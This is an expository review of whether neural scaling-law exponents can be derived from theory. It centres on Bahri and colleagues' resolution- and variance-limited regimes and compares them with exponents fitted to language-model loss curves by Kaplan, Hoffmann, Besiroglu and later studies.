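# Can neural scaling-law exponents be derived from theory? Bahri et al. and the spectral and generalisation arguments

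## Loss curves, exponents and what counts as deriving one

A neural scaling law describes how a neural network's error on new examples falls smoothly as the network gets more adjustable parameters or more training data. Over a wide range, the fall follows a power law, so each doubling of parameters or data multiplies the remaining error by the same factor, which the exponent determines. Developers obtain the exponent by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results, then use it to decide how large a model to train and on how much data.

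*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a theory that traces scaling exponents to the geometry of the data. Other researchers have traced them to word frequencies, the statistics of text, or the mechanics of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says "we still do not know" what determines the exponent.

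### Loss, parameters and data

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. D is the amount of training data, counted in examples for images and in tokens (words or fragments of words) for text. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The test loss, which is the one that matters here, is computed on data that the network never saw in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for instance, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) kept back 660 million of their about 23 billion tokens of web text for testing.

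Two kinds of loss appear throughout the literature, cross-entropy and mean squared error. Language models use cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.3, and certainty in the right answer gives zero. Mean squared error suits numerical targets and is the average of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the true values. If the network outputs 3 and the true value is 5, the squared error is 4.

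The choice of loss function affects the value the curve approaches. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have an average cross-entropy per token equal to the entropy of the text, which is above zero. Under mean squared error with noiseless targets, the loss can fall to zero. Most of the solvable theories use linear models and mean squared error, which Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, call "rather far" from language modelling. Applying a result from one setting to the other therefore requires an argument that it still holds.

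### The loss formula

The usual way to write the dependence on both resources comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

L is the test loss. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited parameters and data, and the rest of L is the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set the height of the two falling terms, and the exponents α_N and α_D set how steeply those terms fall as N and D grow. If data are so plentiful that B/D^α_D is negligible, parameters are the bottleneck and the curve shows only α_N. If the model is very large and data are scarce, the curve shows α_D.

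Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of the ideal predictor, A/N^α_N as the gap between that predictor and the best possible network of size N, and B/D^α_D as the further gap between that network and the one that training produces after a single pass over D tokens. Splitting the loss into these three parts is exact, but it is an assumption that the two gaps follow power laws and that the last gap does not depend on N.

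All five constants then come from fitting the logarithm of the formula to the logarithm of the measured losses. The fit minimises the Huber loss, an error measure that gives outliers little weight, and starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid to avoid getting stuck. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method as still widely used, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that generate text by a different process.

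The formula is popular, but Barkeshli and colleagues object that it lacks theoretical support, often fits worse than the alternatives, and sometimes conflicts with the predictions of simple models. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a form that couples N and D. On one full grid of training runs, the coupled form roughly halved the interpolation error, but both forms did about equally badly far outside the fitted range. A published exponent therefore depends partly on the formula used to fit it, and a small mismatch with theory may come from the formula rather than the theory.

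### What an exponent means

If the reducible loss (the loss minus E) follows a power law in N or D, plotting it against that variable with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line with slope −α. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying N or D by 2^(1/α), a factor that grows rapidly as α shrinks.

| Exponent α | Doubling the resource multiplies the reducible loss by | Growth needed to halve the reducible loss |
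|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.076 | 0.95 | about 9,000 times |

The last row uses the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters. Their formula has no E, so this exponent describes the whole loss, not just the reducible part. Suppose, for example, that E is 1.7, a model's loss is 2.0, and the reducible part, 0.3, has a true exponent of 0.5. Quadrupling the parameters cuts the reducible part to 0.15 and the total to 1.85. A power law fitted to the total without subtracting E would have an exponent of about 0.06. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that, in practice, leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half as large as it is.

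Exponents are also different from coefficients. A better architecture might lower the coefficient A but leave the exponent α_N alone, which shifts the line down without changing its slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that improved models shifted the error but did not seem to change the slope in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Such a shift matters a lot when the exponent is small. At α = 0.076, halving the coefficient lowers the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by 9,000.

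Most theories hold that the data determine the exponent. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that generic features of today's language models fix the exponents, and that the details of the data mostly change the coefficients.

### Four things a theory might achieve

A claim to have "explained" scaling laws can mean different things. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish explaining the law's functional form from explaining its particular exponent. Two more distinctions are useful, because a theory can have implications for exponents without giving the value of one.

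The power-law shape of the loss curve needs an explanation, because the loss might have fallen exponentially or in steps. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) built a deliberately simple model of learning and found that many distributions of data lead to power laws but some do not. An explanation fails if its assumptions imply a different curve, or if the measured loss departs from a power law once experiments cover a wider range. A good fit inside the measured range is weak evidence, and *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues for judging scaling laws by how well they extrapolate. Anwar and colleagues cite a strict standard from elsewhere in science, under which a power law is useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude.

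The loss can follow a power law even when the data don't contain one. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 nodes. Neither the walks nor the network had any power-law structure, but the loss still followed a power law. Power laws in the data, such as the one in word frequencies, are a popular explanation for the power law in the loss. This result means they can't be required in general, though they may still be sufficient, and they may still be what matters for language.

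**Relating one exponent to another.** Kaplan and colleagues combined their fitted exponents for model size, training steps and batch size into a formula for the compute exponent. Their numbers give 0.052, compared with roughly 0.050 from the compute curve. Bahri and colleagues derive a relation of this type for a class of linear models, in which α_N equals α_D. Such a relation fails if separately measured exponents depart from it by more than their errors. Even if it holds, it doesn't determine the exponents' values, since α_N and α_D are equal whether both are 0.1 or both are 0.5.

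A theory that relates an exponent to a property of the data must name one that researchers can measure without looking at the loss curve. Bahri and colleagues use the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics about how words depend on earlier words. Researchers can test such a theory by changing the property and checking whether the exponent changes as predicted. Two datasets that share the property but have different exponents would also count against the theory, provided the networks and training were comparable. A successful test is stronger evidence when the predicted relation is more specific. If the exponent is proportional to 1/d, doubling the dimension halves the exponent, but its value can't be calculated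 without the constant of proportionality.

Simon and colleagues say the decisive test is to predict the exponent's value before training the model, and that no framework can yet pass it robustly across realistic settings. A prediction fails if it misses the measured exponent by more than the combined uncertainty of the two. It also fails, less visibly, if the theorist adjusts a constant after seeing the loss curve.

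The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues has no free parameters, but its prediction is not made strictly before training, because it needs a well-trained model to start from. One of the theory's two statistics, the rate at which text becomes more predictable with more context, is too hard to measure by direct counting, so they estimate it from language models trained on the largest sample available. This is not circular, because they use how the loss changes with context length to predict how it changes with the amount of data. The method would be most useful if a modest model were enough to forecast the loss of much larger ones.

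A theory can also predict numerical exponents without measuring the data. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of one third for data, and one third for parameters in well-proportioned models, regardless of the text. This makes their view unusually easy to refute, because a reliable exponent far from one third would contradict it, provided their assumptions hold for the model and range of sizes measured.

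### Bounds and estimates

Many results in learning theory are upper bounds on the loss. A typical theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the loss is at most a constant times D^(−0.1), so in the long run it falls at least that fast. A curve with an exponent of 0.1 satisfies this bound, but so does one with an exponent of 0.5 or one that falls exponentially. An upper bound on the loss therefore gives only a lower limit for the exponent. To determine the exponent, a theorist needs either a matching lower bound, showing that the loss can't fall any faster, or a calculation of the loss in the typical case.

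Bahri and colleagues prove that the loss is bounded by a constant times D^(−1/d). In a short passage headed "From Bounds to Estimates", they then say explicitly that they expect such bounds to serve generically as estimates too. This step adds assumptions about how smooth the functions are, and under those assumptions the exponent is at least 2/d, twice what the theorems guarantee. A measured exponent of 4/d would be consistent with the theorems but would not follow from them.

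Measured exponents can also be smaller than theory predicts. Hestness and colleagues surveyed earlier work, which mostly gave exponents of 0.5 or 1 for data, and then measured values between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks. These results do not refute the theorems, which rest on assumptions that real tasks may violate, such as that some network in the family can represent the correct answer exactly. The researchers tried to approximate the theoretical conditions in German-to-English translation, using networks of fixed size and the same measure of error as the theory. The exponents were 0.36 and 0.30, compared with the predicted 0.5. They could not control the distribution of the data or ensure that the family contained a correct model, and they suggest that this may account for part of the gap.

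Hoffmann and colleagues encountered the same problem. They quote theoretical rates of one half for both falling terms, taking the parameter rate from results on two-layer networks and the data rate from the theory of step-by-step optimisation, but their fitted exponents are 0.34 and 0.28 respectively. General theory of this kind suggests what the terms might look like, but the exponents' values still came from the fit.

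### Two families of argument

Most attempts to get from the data to the exponent start in one of two places.

One explanation is based on resolution. It treats the possible inputs as points in a space where the correct answer varies smoothly. A network with limited data or parameters can divide this space into only so many patches and give a rough answer in each, so its error depends on how wide the patches are. Halving their width takes twice as many patches on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. The exponent is therefore smaller when the data vary in more directions, because each gain in resolution takes more data or parameters. The number of these directions, called the intrinsic dimension, is usually far below the number of raw inputs. A photograph may have a million pixels, for example, but real photographs vary in far fewer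 than a million ways.

The other starting point is the kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as the model treats them. Take two inputs, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other, and arrange these numbers in a table:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Treated as a matrix, this table stretches or shrinks two patterns without otherwise changing them. It multiplies (1, 1), in which both inputs have the same answer, by 1.8, and (1, −1), in which they have opposite answers, by 0.2. These patterns are the eigenvectors and the multipliers are the eigenvalues. A model with this kernel, trained in small steps on squared error, learns the shared answer nine times as fast as the difference between the answers, because the inputs are nearly alike under this kernel.

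A whole dataset contains very many patterns, which can be ranked by eigenvalue from largest to smallest. Only a few patterns matter much if the eigenvalues fall quickly. When they fall slowly, many faint patterns remain to be learned, and each increase in data or parameters captures only a few more of them. If the eigenvalues follow a power law in their rank, the loss can follow one as a result, with an exponent that depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

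The kernel argument is exact for models that are linear in fixed features. A simple example is the random-feature model, a network whose internal weights are set at random and then frozen. Only the final layer is trained, and it forms a weighted sum of the frozen features. Training is then ordinary linear regression, and the kernel describes the model completely. Very wide neural networks, when set up in a certain way, behave almost like this because their internal features barely change during training.

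The two families are connected because the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on data of dimension d must fall at some minimum rate or faster, and that minimum depends on d. This is again a bound, and Bahri and colleagues turn it into an exponent by assuming that the eigenvalues of typical kernels fall no faster than they must. Ordinary networks also change their features as they learn, which is why Cagnetta and colleagues think that fixed-kernel theories offer only limited guidance about language models.

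## Measured exponents in language models

A theory of scaling exponents has to match measured values, and the published values for language models disagree by far more than their error bars. The parameter exponent ranges from 0.076 to about 0.5, and the data exponent from 0.095 to about 0.5. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers ran their experiments and fitted the results.

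### Three fits and two sets of experiments

Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponents for parameters and data in separate experiments on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For parameters, they trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on the whole dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling, and obtained 0.076. For data, they trained a single 36-layer design on subsets, the smallest with 22 million tokens, ended each run once the test loss stopped improving, and obtained 0.095. Fitting one formula to both variables at once gave 0.076 for parameters and 0.103 for data.

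Their largest models showed no sign of approaching an irreducible loss, and their formulas leave out E. Their N also excludes embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers for the network to process.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues instead fitted E and included embeddings in the parameter count. They used more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, with E at 1.69 nats.

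D also means different things in the two papers, so their data exponents could differ even if both fits were perfect. Kaplan's models trained on the same subset many times, so D counts distinct tokens. Hoffmann's models saw almost every token only once, so D measures the length of training as well as the amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked Hoffmann's fit by recovering 245 training runs from a chart in the paper. They read each model's loss from the colour of its point, to within about 0.01. After setting aside five outliers, all trained on very few tokens for their size, they fitted the same formula in the same way:

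L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Both exponents have standard errors of about 0.02. The parameter exponent is close to Hoffmann's value, but the data exponent is about four standard errors higher. One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the objective so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The paper also rounds the data exponent to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone inflates the data term by 13%.

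The refit is better supported. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it implies training on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's constants imply about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at about 20, and their two other methods gave similar ratios.

### One exponent or many

Barkeshli and colleagues returned to the recovered Chinchilla data in 2026. The usual formula gave them, as expected, exponents of 0.347 for parameters and 0.367 for data. They then fitted a separate curve in D for each N, which let the data exponent vary with model size. The data exponents now ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they removed two extreme outliers. The squared error fell about sixfold, partly because the separate curves have many more adjustable constants, but the improvement still suggests that 0.37 is a kind of average over model sizes. They could not do the same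 for the parameter exponent because too few runs shared the same D.

The same group also trained small two-layer transformer language models with a context length of 100 tokens on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The exponent in N ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 with a mean of 0.354, and the exponent in D from 0.48 to 0.55 with a mean of 0.511. So the parameter exponent of the Chinchilla refit does not depend on deep networks or long contexts. The data exponent was higher than the refit's.

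The subscript in their symbols denotes the resource held fixed, so their α_D is the exponent in N at fixed D, and their β_N is the exponent in D at fixed N. Their α_D of 0.354 therefore corresponds to α_N in the Chinchilla formula, not to the data exponent, as the subscript might suggest.

### What leaving out E does to the exponent

Leaving out E, which makes a fitted exponent too small, can account for much of the gap between 0.076 and 0.35. Suppose that data are unlimited and the loss follows this formula exactly, with constants close to the refit's:

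L = 1.8 + 480/N^0.35

At N = 10^8 the second term is 0.76 and the loss is 2.56. At N = 10^10 the second term is 0.15 and the loss is 1.95. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of

ln(2.56/1.95) / ln(100) ≈ 0.06

although the true exponent is 0.35. The line also fails outside the two points. Extended to N = 10^12, it gives a loss of 1.49, which is below the floor of 1.8. The formula gives 1.83.

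The log-log slope of the total loss at a given model size equals the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. In the example, that share is 30% at 10^8 parameters and 8% at 10^10, so the apparent exponent drops from 0.10 to 0.03. An exponent fitted without the irreducible loss E therefore depends on the model sizes tested, even if the underlying law is the same.

Barkeshli and colleagues show the same effect in real models. They fitted the loss against N, with and without E, for six models from Pythia, a public family trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Including E nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error by almost a factor of ten.

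However, fitting E makes the exponent harder to determine. None of these models comes near its loss floor, so E is an extrapolation, and a change in E can partly offset a change in the exponent. *Ambiguous Fits* finds that the constants that fit a simple synthetic curve almost equally well form a long, curved region instead of a small patch around the true values. For four published sets of training runs, the paper compares the standard fit with others that match the measurements at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, these fits differ by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predict is needed to reach a given loss.

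Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure fails to find the best fit. Its error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Better optimisation would not remove all of the spread, since two fits to synthetic data still differed by a factor of 75 when both were within 1% of the best possible error. A bootstrap error of 0.02 on an exponent doesn't fully account for this uncertainty, or account at all for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

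### Embeddings, schedules and the range of sizes

Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from the parameter count, N, because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. But this stretches the horizontal axis, because embeddings make up most of a small model's parameters. In Barkeshli's two-layer models, for example, the internal width ran from 64 to 2,048 and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Without embeddings, the standard count rises from about 98,000 parameters for the narrowest model to 101 million for the widest, a factor of about 1,000. With embeddings, it rises from 3.3 million to 204 million, a factor of about 60. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so the average slope on logarithmic axes is 1.7 times steeper when N includes embeddings.

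Whether embeddings count as parameters also explains much of a well-known dispute over how to allocate compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to each result with the same shallow models by including or excluding embeddings, in line with earlier studies they cite.

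Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's results to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and it normally falls during a run. Kaplan's schedule had the same length for every model, equivalent to about 130 billion tokens. Partway through a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end at that point. Treating this loss as the result of a shorter run therefore underestimates how well models can do with less data. The criticism applies mainly to Kaplan's analysis of training time and compute, since the data exponent of 0.095 came from separate runs on subsets of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement without changing the schedule, though they allow that schedules may matter more in deeper networks.

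Another influence is parameterisation, the rules for setting initial weights and learning rates as a network grows wider. The figures of 0.354 and 0.511 come from the standard rules. Maximal update parameterisation instead aims to keep the internal features changing at a similar rate at every width. With it, two-layer models gave mean exponents of 0.50 in N and 0.41 in D, making the parameter exponent the larger of the two. Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the comparison is confounded because these models also read 50 tokens at a time instead of 100 and trained on smaller batches.

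The range of model sizes also affects the fit. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted constants shifted with the range of points included, both in nearly all their own fits and in the Chinchilla data, and their confidence intervals don't account for this shift.

### Newer fits and doubts about the formula

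Additive fits to the largest recent grids of training runs give exponents not far from the Chinchilla values. *Skaling* reports exponents of 0.27 for parameters and 0.24 for data on Farseer, a 2025 collection of 404 runs with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters. It reports 0.34 and 0.31 on a new grid of 134 runs with models of up to 4.9 billion parameters.

But the paper also gives evidence against the additive formula behind those numbers. If the loss is one term in N plus another in D, the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. The researchers estimated this interaction directly from the Farseer runs, without assuming any scaling formula, and it was different from zero across the whole grid. They propose adding one constant, k:

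L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

Setting k to 1 recovers the additive formula. The fits gave k = 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on the new grid. For the largest runs on the new grid, which were not used in the fit, the average error dropped from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1 and the extra constant helped little.

If k differs from 1, "the parameter exponent" can mean two different numbers. With unlimited data, the B term vanishes and the reducible loss falls as N to the power −ak, an exponent of about 0.23 on the new grid. With D fixed and N so large that the A term is small beside the B term, the loss approaches its limit for that D, and the remaining gap shrinks with exponent a, which is 0.73. The two exponents differ by a factor of about three, though both come from the same fitted surface. Under the additive formula they would be equal.

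The choice of runs can change an additive exponent nearly as much. Fitting only the lower-compute runs along two edges of the new grid raised the additive parameter exponent from 0.34 to 0.52, but moved the coupled formula's exponent for unlimited data only from about 0.23 to 0.24. That stability is evidence for the coupled form, but the split between k and E remains uncertain. On Farseer, introducing k lowered the fitted E from 0.45 almost to zero. The researchers do not believe that the true floor is zero, because their runs are too small to separate a slowly falling term from a constant.

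Other papers point to similar weaknesses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the additive formula describes the complete Chinchilla data well, but predicts less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) stresses that the fitted runs need a range of data-to-parameter ratios. If N and D always grow in proportion, a fit can't reliably separate their effects on the loss.

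Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, give up the single power law altogether. Their formula covers several variables at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. For one variable x and one change of slope, its central part is

b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

The exponent is c₀ when x^c₁ is far below d, because the bracket is then close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ when x^c₁ is far above d. The constant f, positive here, sets how gradually the exponent changes. Further constants let the formula include more breaks, a floor for the loss, and the rise in loss that comes with overfitting. The researchers report that, on a varied set of architectures and tasks, this formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than the additive one.

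A formula this flexible may fit quirks of the training procedure as easily as a real change in the law, so its success doesn't prove that language-model exponents change with scale. But there is some independent evidence of bending. Under the additive formula, the best model size is an exact power of the compute budget, whatever the value of E. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this relation curved downwards in their data. If the exponents do drift, a theory that predicts a constant value can be right only over some range of sizes, which it must specify.

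### Which value a theory is tested against

The table collects the main fits. The last two rows give the coupled formula's exponents when the other resource is unlimited.

| Fit | E fitted? | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, separate fits | No | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Yes | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same experiments | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
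| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, standard rules | Yes | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, maximal update | Yes | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| *Skaling*, Farseer, additive | Yes | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| *Skaling*, new grid, additive | Yes | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| *Skaling*, Farseer, coupled | Yes | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| *Skaling*, new grid, coupled | Yes | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Liu and Gore's prediction of one third for both exponents agrees closely with the Chinchilla refit and the additive fit to the new grid. It is too high by almost half or more compared with the coupled fit to that same grid, and by a factor of about four compared with Kaplan's values. Bahri and colleagues' relation for linear models, α_N = α_D, also matches some results and not others. The Chinchilla refit agrees with it to within the errors, but Hoffmann's original fit to the same experiments seemed to contradict it. Barkeshli's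 two-layer models deviate from it in opposite directions under the two parameterisations.

Kaplan's values were fitted without E, so they are the least suitable for testing a theory of the reducible loss. The choice among the others depends on what the theory holds fixed. A prediction for unlimited data should be compared with an estimate of that limit, not with a curve measured at one value of D, unless there is evidence that the two agree. The choice of value matters a lot for theories in which the exponent is proportional to 1/d, because replacing 0.076 with 0.35 divides the required dimension d by 4.6.

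## What Bahri and colleagues claimed, and why some exponents equal one

The coupled formula in *Skaling* gives each resource two exponents, one for when that resource is the bottleneck and one for when the other is. Bahri and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in theory, for both parameters and data. In their theory, a resource's exponent depends on the data when that resource is the bottleneck, and equals one for any data when the other resource is.

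### The paper and its four regimes

Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma released the paper as a preprint in February 2021, about a year after Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents in language models. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in June 2024. The published abstract makes the same main claims, with two changes in wording that don't alter the predictions. It refers to the "population loss", the average loss over the whole distribution that the data come from, which the test loss estimates. It also presents the theory as explaining "the origins of" scaling laws.

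| Resource that grows | Condition | Kind of scaling | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | N fixed, D much larger than N | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | Network effectively unlimited | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |
| Width | D fixed, width much larger than D | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Parameters | Data effectively unlimited | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |

Resolution-limited scaling is named after the resolution argument. Variance-limited scaling concerns the random part of the error, which varies with the training set or the random starting weights.

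Bahri and colleagues call these four "regimes", which could suggest that a network is in only one of them at a time. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, stress that this is wrong. One resource is always the bottleneck, and the loss follows a resolution-limited curve in that resource and a variance-limited curve in the other. Take a very wide network trained on little data, so that data are the bottleneck. If w is the width, its loss is roughly

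L(w, D) ≈ E + B/D^α_D + C/w

Suppose the data term is 0.40, α_D is 0.35 and the width term is 0.04. Doubling the width saves 0.02, and widening can never save more than 0.04. Doubling the data saves about 0.09. The width exponent of one is nearly three times α_D, but the width term matters much less because it only describes how the loss approaches a floor set by the data. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan call exponent-one scaling "trivial" and reserve "regime" for the different ways in which data and model can determine the resolution-limited exponents.

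### How firm each claim is

The claims range from theorems to conjectures. The theorems are the upper bounds on the loss, which require the network and the target to be smooth. Using these bounds to estimate the loss is heuristic.

The exponent-one results assume that training has a well-behaved limit as the data or the width becomes infinite. Bahri and colleagues confirm these results by direct calculation for random-feature models. In the same models, they also derive α_N = α_D and relate both exponents to how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. This derivation uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that often gives correct answers but is not generally rigorous.

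Experiments on real networks support the exponent-one results. They also support a link between exponent and dimension in teacher-student experiments, where one network learns to imitate another and the researchers choose the dimension themselves. Bahri and colleagues call that link "less clear" on standard image datasets. Their broadest claim is a conjecture that scaling laws depend on the data, but "perhaps" only through large-scale properties such as a spectrum or a dimension.

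The paper contains no language-model experiments, and all its real data are images. It does not derive the values of any of the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. Bahri and colleagues consider resolution-limited scaling closer to how people train networks in practice, so they did not offer exponent one as an explanation for values such as 0.076.

### Why the gap closes as 1/D

Suppose we train a fixed network many times, each time on a fresh sample of D examples. The training loss is an average over the sample, so it differs a little from the population loss. If the errors on individual examples are independent and have variance σ², the average has variance σ²/D and typically differs from the population loss by about σ/√D.

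It might seem that the test loss of the trained network should be off by a similar amount, which would give an exponent of one half. The average effect is much smaller. Write δ for the error in the training loss, and assume that the outcome of training depends smoothly on δ. Then the test loss is

L = L_∞ + a·δ + b·δ² + …

where L_∞ is the loss after training on unlimited data. A random sample has no systematic error, so δ averages to zero over many samples and the term a·δ drops out. The average of δ² is the variance, σ²/D. Therefore

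average L = L_∞ + bσ²/D + …

In a real network δ is a function of all the parameters instead of a single number. Each part of it still has zero mean and a variance proportional to 1/D, so the result is the same.

The result requires the outcome to depend smoothly on the training loss, which fails if a tiny change in the sample can lead the network to a very different solution. It also describes an average. In a single run, the term a·δ remains and shrinks only as 1/√D, so it can hide the 1/D term. Training to the minimum removes this problem because the population loss is flat at its own minimum, so a is zero.

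A simple example is a model with one parameter, which outputs the same number for every input. When trained on squared error, it outputs the average of the D training targets. If the targets have variance σ², its expected test error is σ² + σ²/D. The gap between this error and its infinite-data limit is σ²/D, so the exponent is one at every D.

With more parameters, the exponent becomes one only when data are plentiful. In ordinary linear regression with N parameters, Gaussian inputs and target noise of variance σ², the expected gap is

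σ²N/(D − N − 1)

The slope of this expression on logarithmic axes is about 1.01 at D = 100N, but about 2 at D = 2N. As D falls towards N, the gap grows without limit, because the model has just enough freedom to fit the noise in every training example. The prediction therefore requires D to be much larger than N.

Bahri and colleagues do the corresponding calculation for random-feature models. Training depends on a matrix of products of features, averaged over the sample. This matrix equals its population value plus a random error with zero mean and variance proportional to 1/D. Substituting it into the formula for the loss gives the infinite-data loss plus a constant divided by D, where the constant involves averages of products of four features.

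### Why the gap closes as 1/width

The width w of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. The kernel of a very wide network is close to an average over these units, each of which contributes a rough measure of how similar two inputs are. Because the starting weights are random, the kernel varies from one initialisation to the next, and the variance of an average over w units is proportional to 1/w.

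At infinite width the variation disappears, and the trained network depends on the data but not on its starting weights. At finite width, the previous argument applies with the error in the kernel in place of δ. The first-order term averages out, and the second-order term leaves a gap proportional to 1/w. When all layers are trained, the average kernel can also shift with width, but this shift is of order 1/w, so the exponent stays the same.

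The gap therefore comes largely from variation among networks that differ only in their random initial weights. If so, averaging the outputs of many such networks should remove most of the gap, which researchers can test directly.

An exponent of one in width usually means an exponent of about one half in the parameter count N. Two neighbouring hidden layers of width w have w² connections between them, so at fixed depth N grows roughly as w², and 1/w scales roughly as N^(−1/2). Random-feature models are an exception because they train one number per feature, so N equals the width and both exponents are one. The derivation holds depth fixed, whereas developers of language models usually make larger models deeper as well as wider.

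### The original tests

To test the prediction for data, Bahri and colleagues needed networks small enough for D to be much larger than N. Most had three layers of 8 units. Full-size images would have given these networks too many parameters, because every pixel needs its own connection to each unit in the first layer. The researchers therefore shrank the images by replacing blocks of pixels with single values, which cut a colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 3,072 numbers to 192. The networks then had on the order of 1,000 parameters. The researchers averaged each loss over 20 draws of the training data, as the theory requires.

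The test for width used the opposite extreme, training networks with two hidden layers, between 64 and 11,585 units wide, on only 100 images for 100 to 500 steps. For every random initialisation, the researchers also trained a linearised copy of the network, whose loss approximates the infinite-width limit, and subtracted that loss before averaging over 50 initialisations. The subtraction reveals a small 1/w term that much larger random variation would otherwise hide.

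The measured exponents were close to one in both tests, across several image datasets, fully connected and convolutional networks, two kinds of activation function, and both cross-entropy and squared error. This agreement is good evidence that the argument does not depend on details of the data or the loss function. However, the tests used small learning rates and avoided mini-batch noise by using the whole training set at every step. In the width test, the learning rates were kept low enough to avoid an unstable phase of training in which the linear approximation breaks down.

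A third experiment fitted the theory less well. Bahri and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on random subsets of the internal features of EfficientNet-B5, an image network already trained on a large photograph collection. They observed all four kinds of scaling, but with weak regularisation the variance-limited exponents departed from one. They suggest that the peak in the loss near D = N, which also appears in the regression formula, interferes with the scaling.

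### Where exponent one begins and where it fails

The theory does not predict how much data a network of a given width can be trained on before the 1/w gap matters. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, looked for that point by training networks to reproduce polynomials. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, one for each combination of 20 training sets and 20 initialisations. They defined the onset as the value of D at which variation between initialisations accounts for half of the test loss.

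The onset came surprisingly early, at a D proportional to the square root of the width. For these polynomials, the infinite-width loss falls as 1/D², while the variance between initialisations is of order 1/w. The onset occurs where the two are about equal. Ignoring constants, that is when D is about √w, or roughly 30 examples for a width of 1,000. On a harder task with a data exponent of 0.5, the same reasoning would put the onset near w², or a million examples for the same width.

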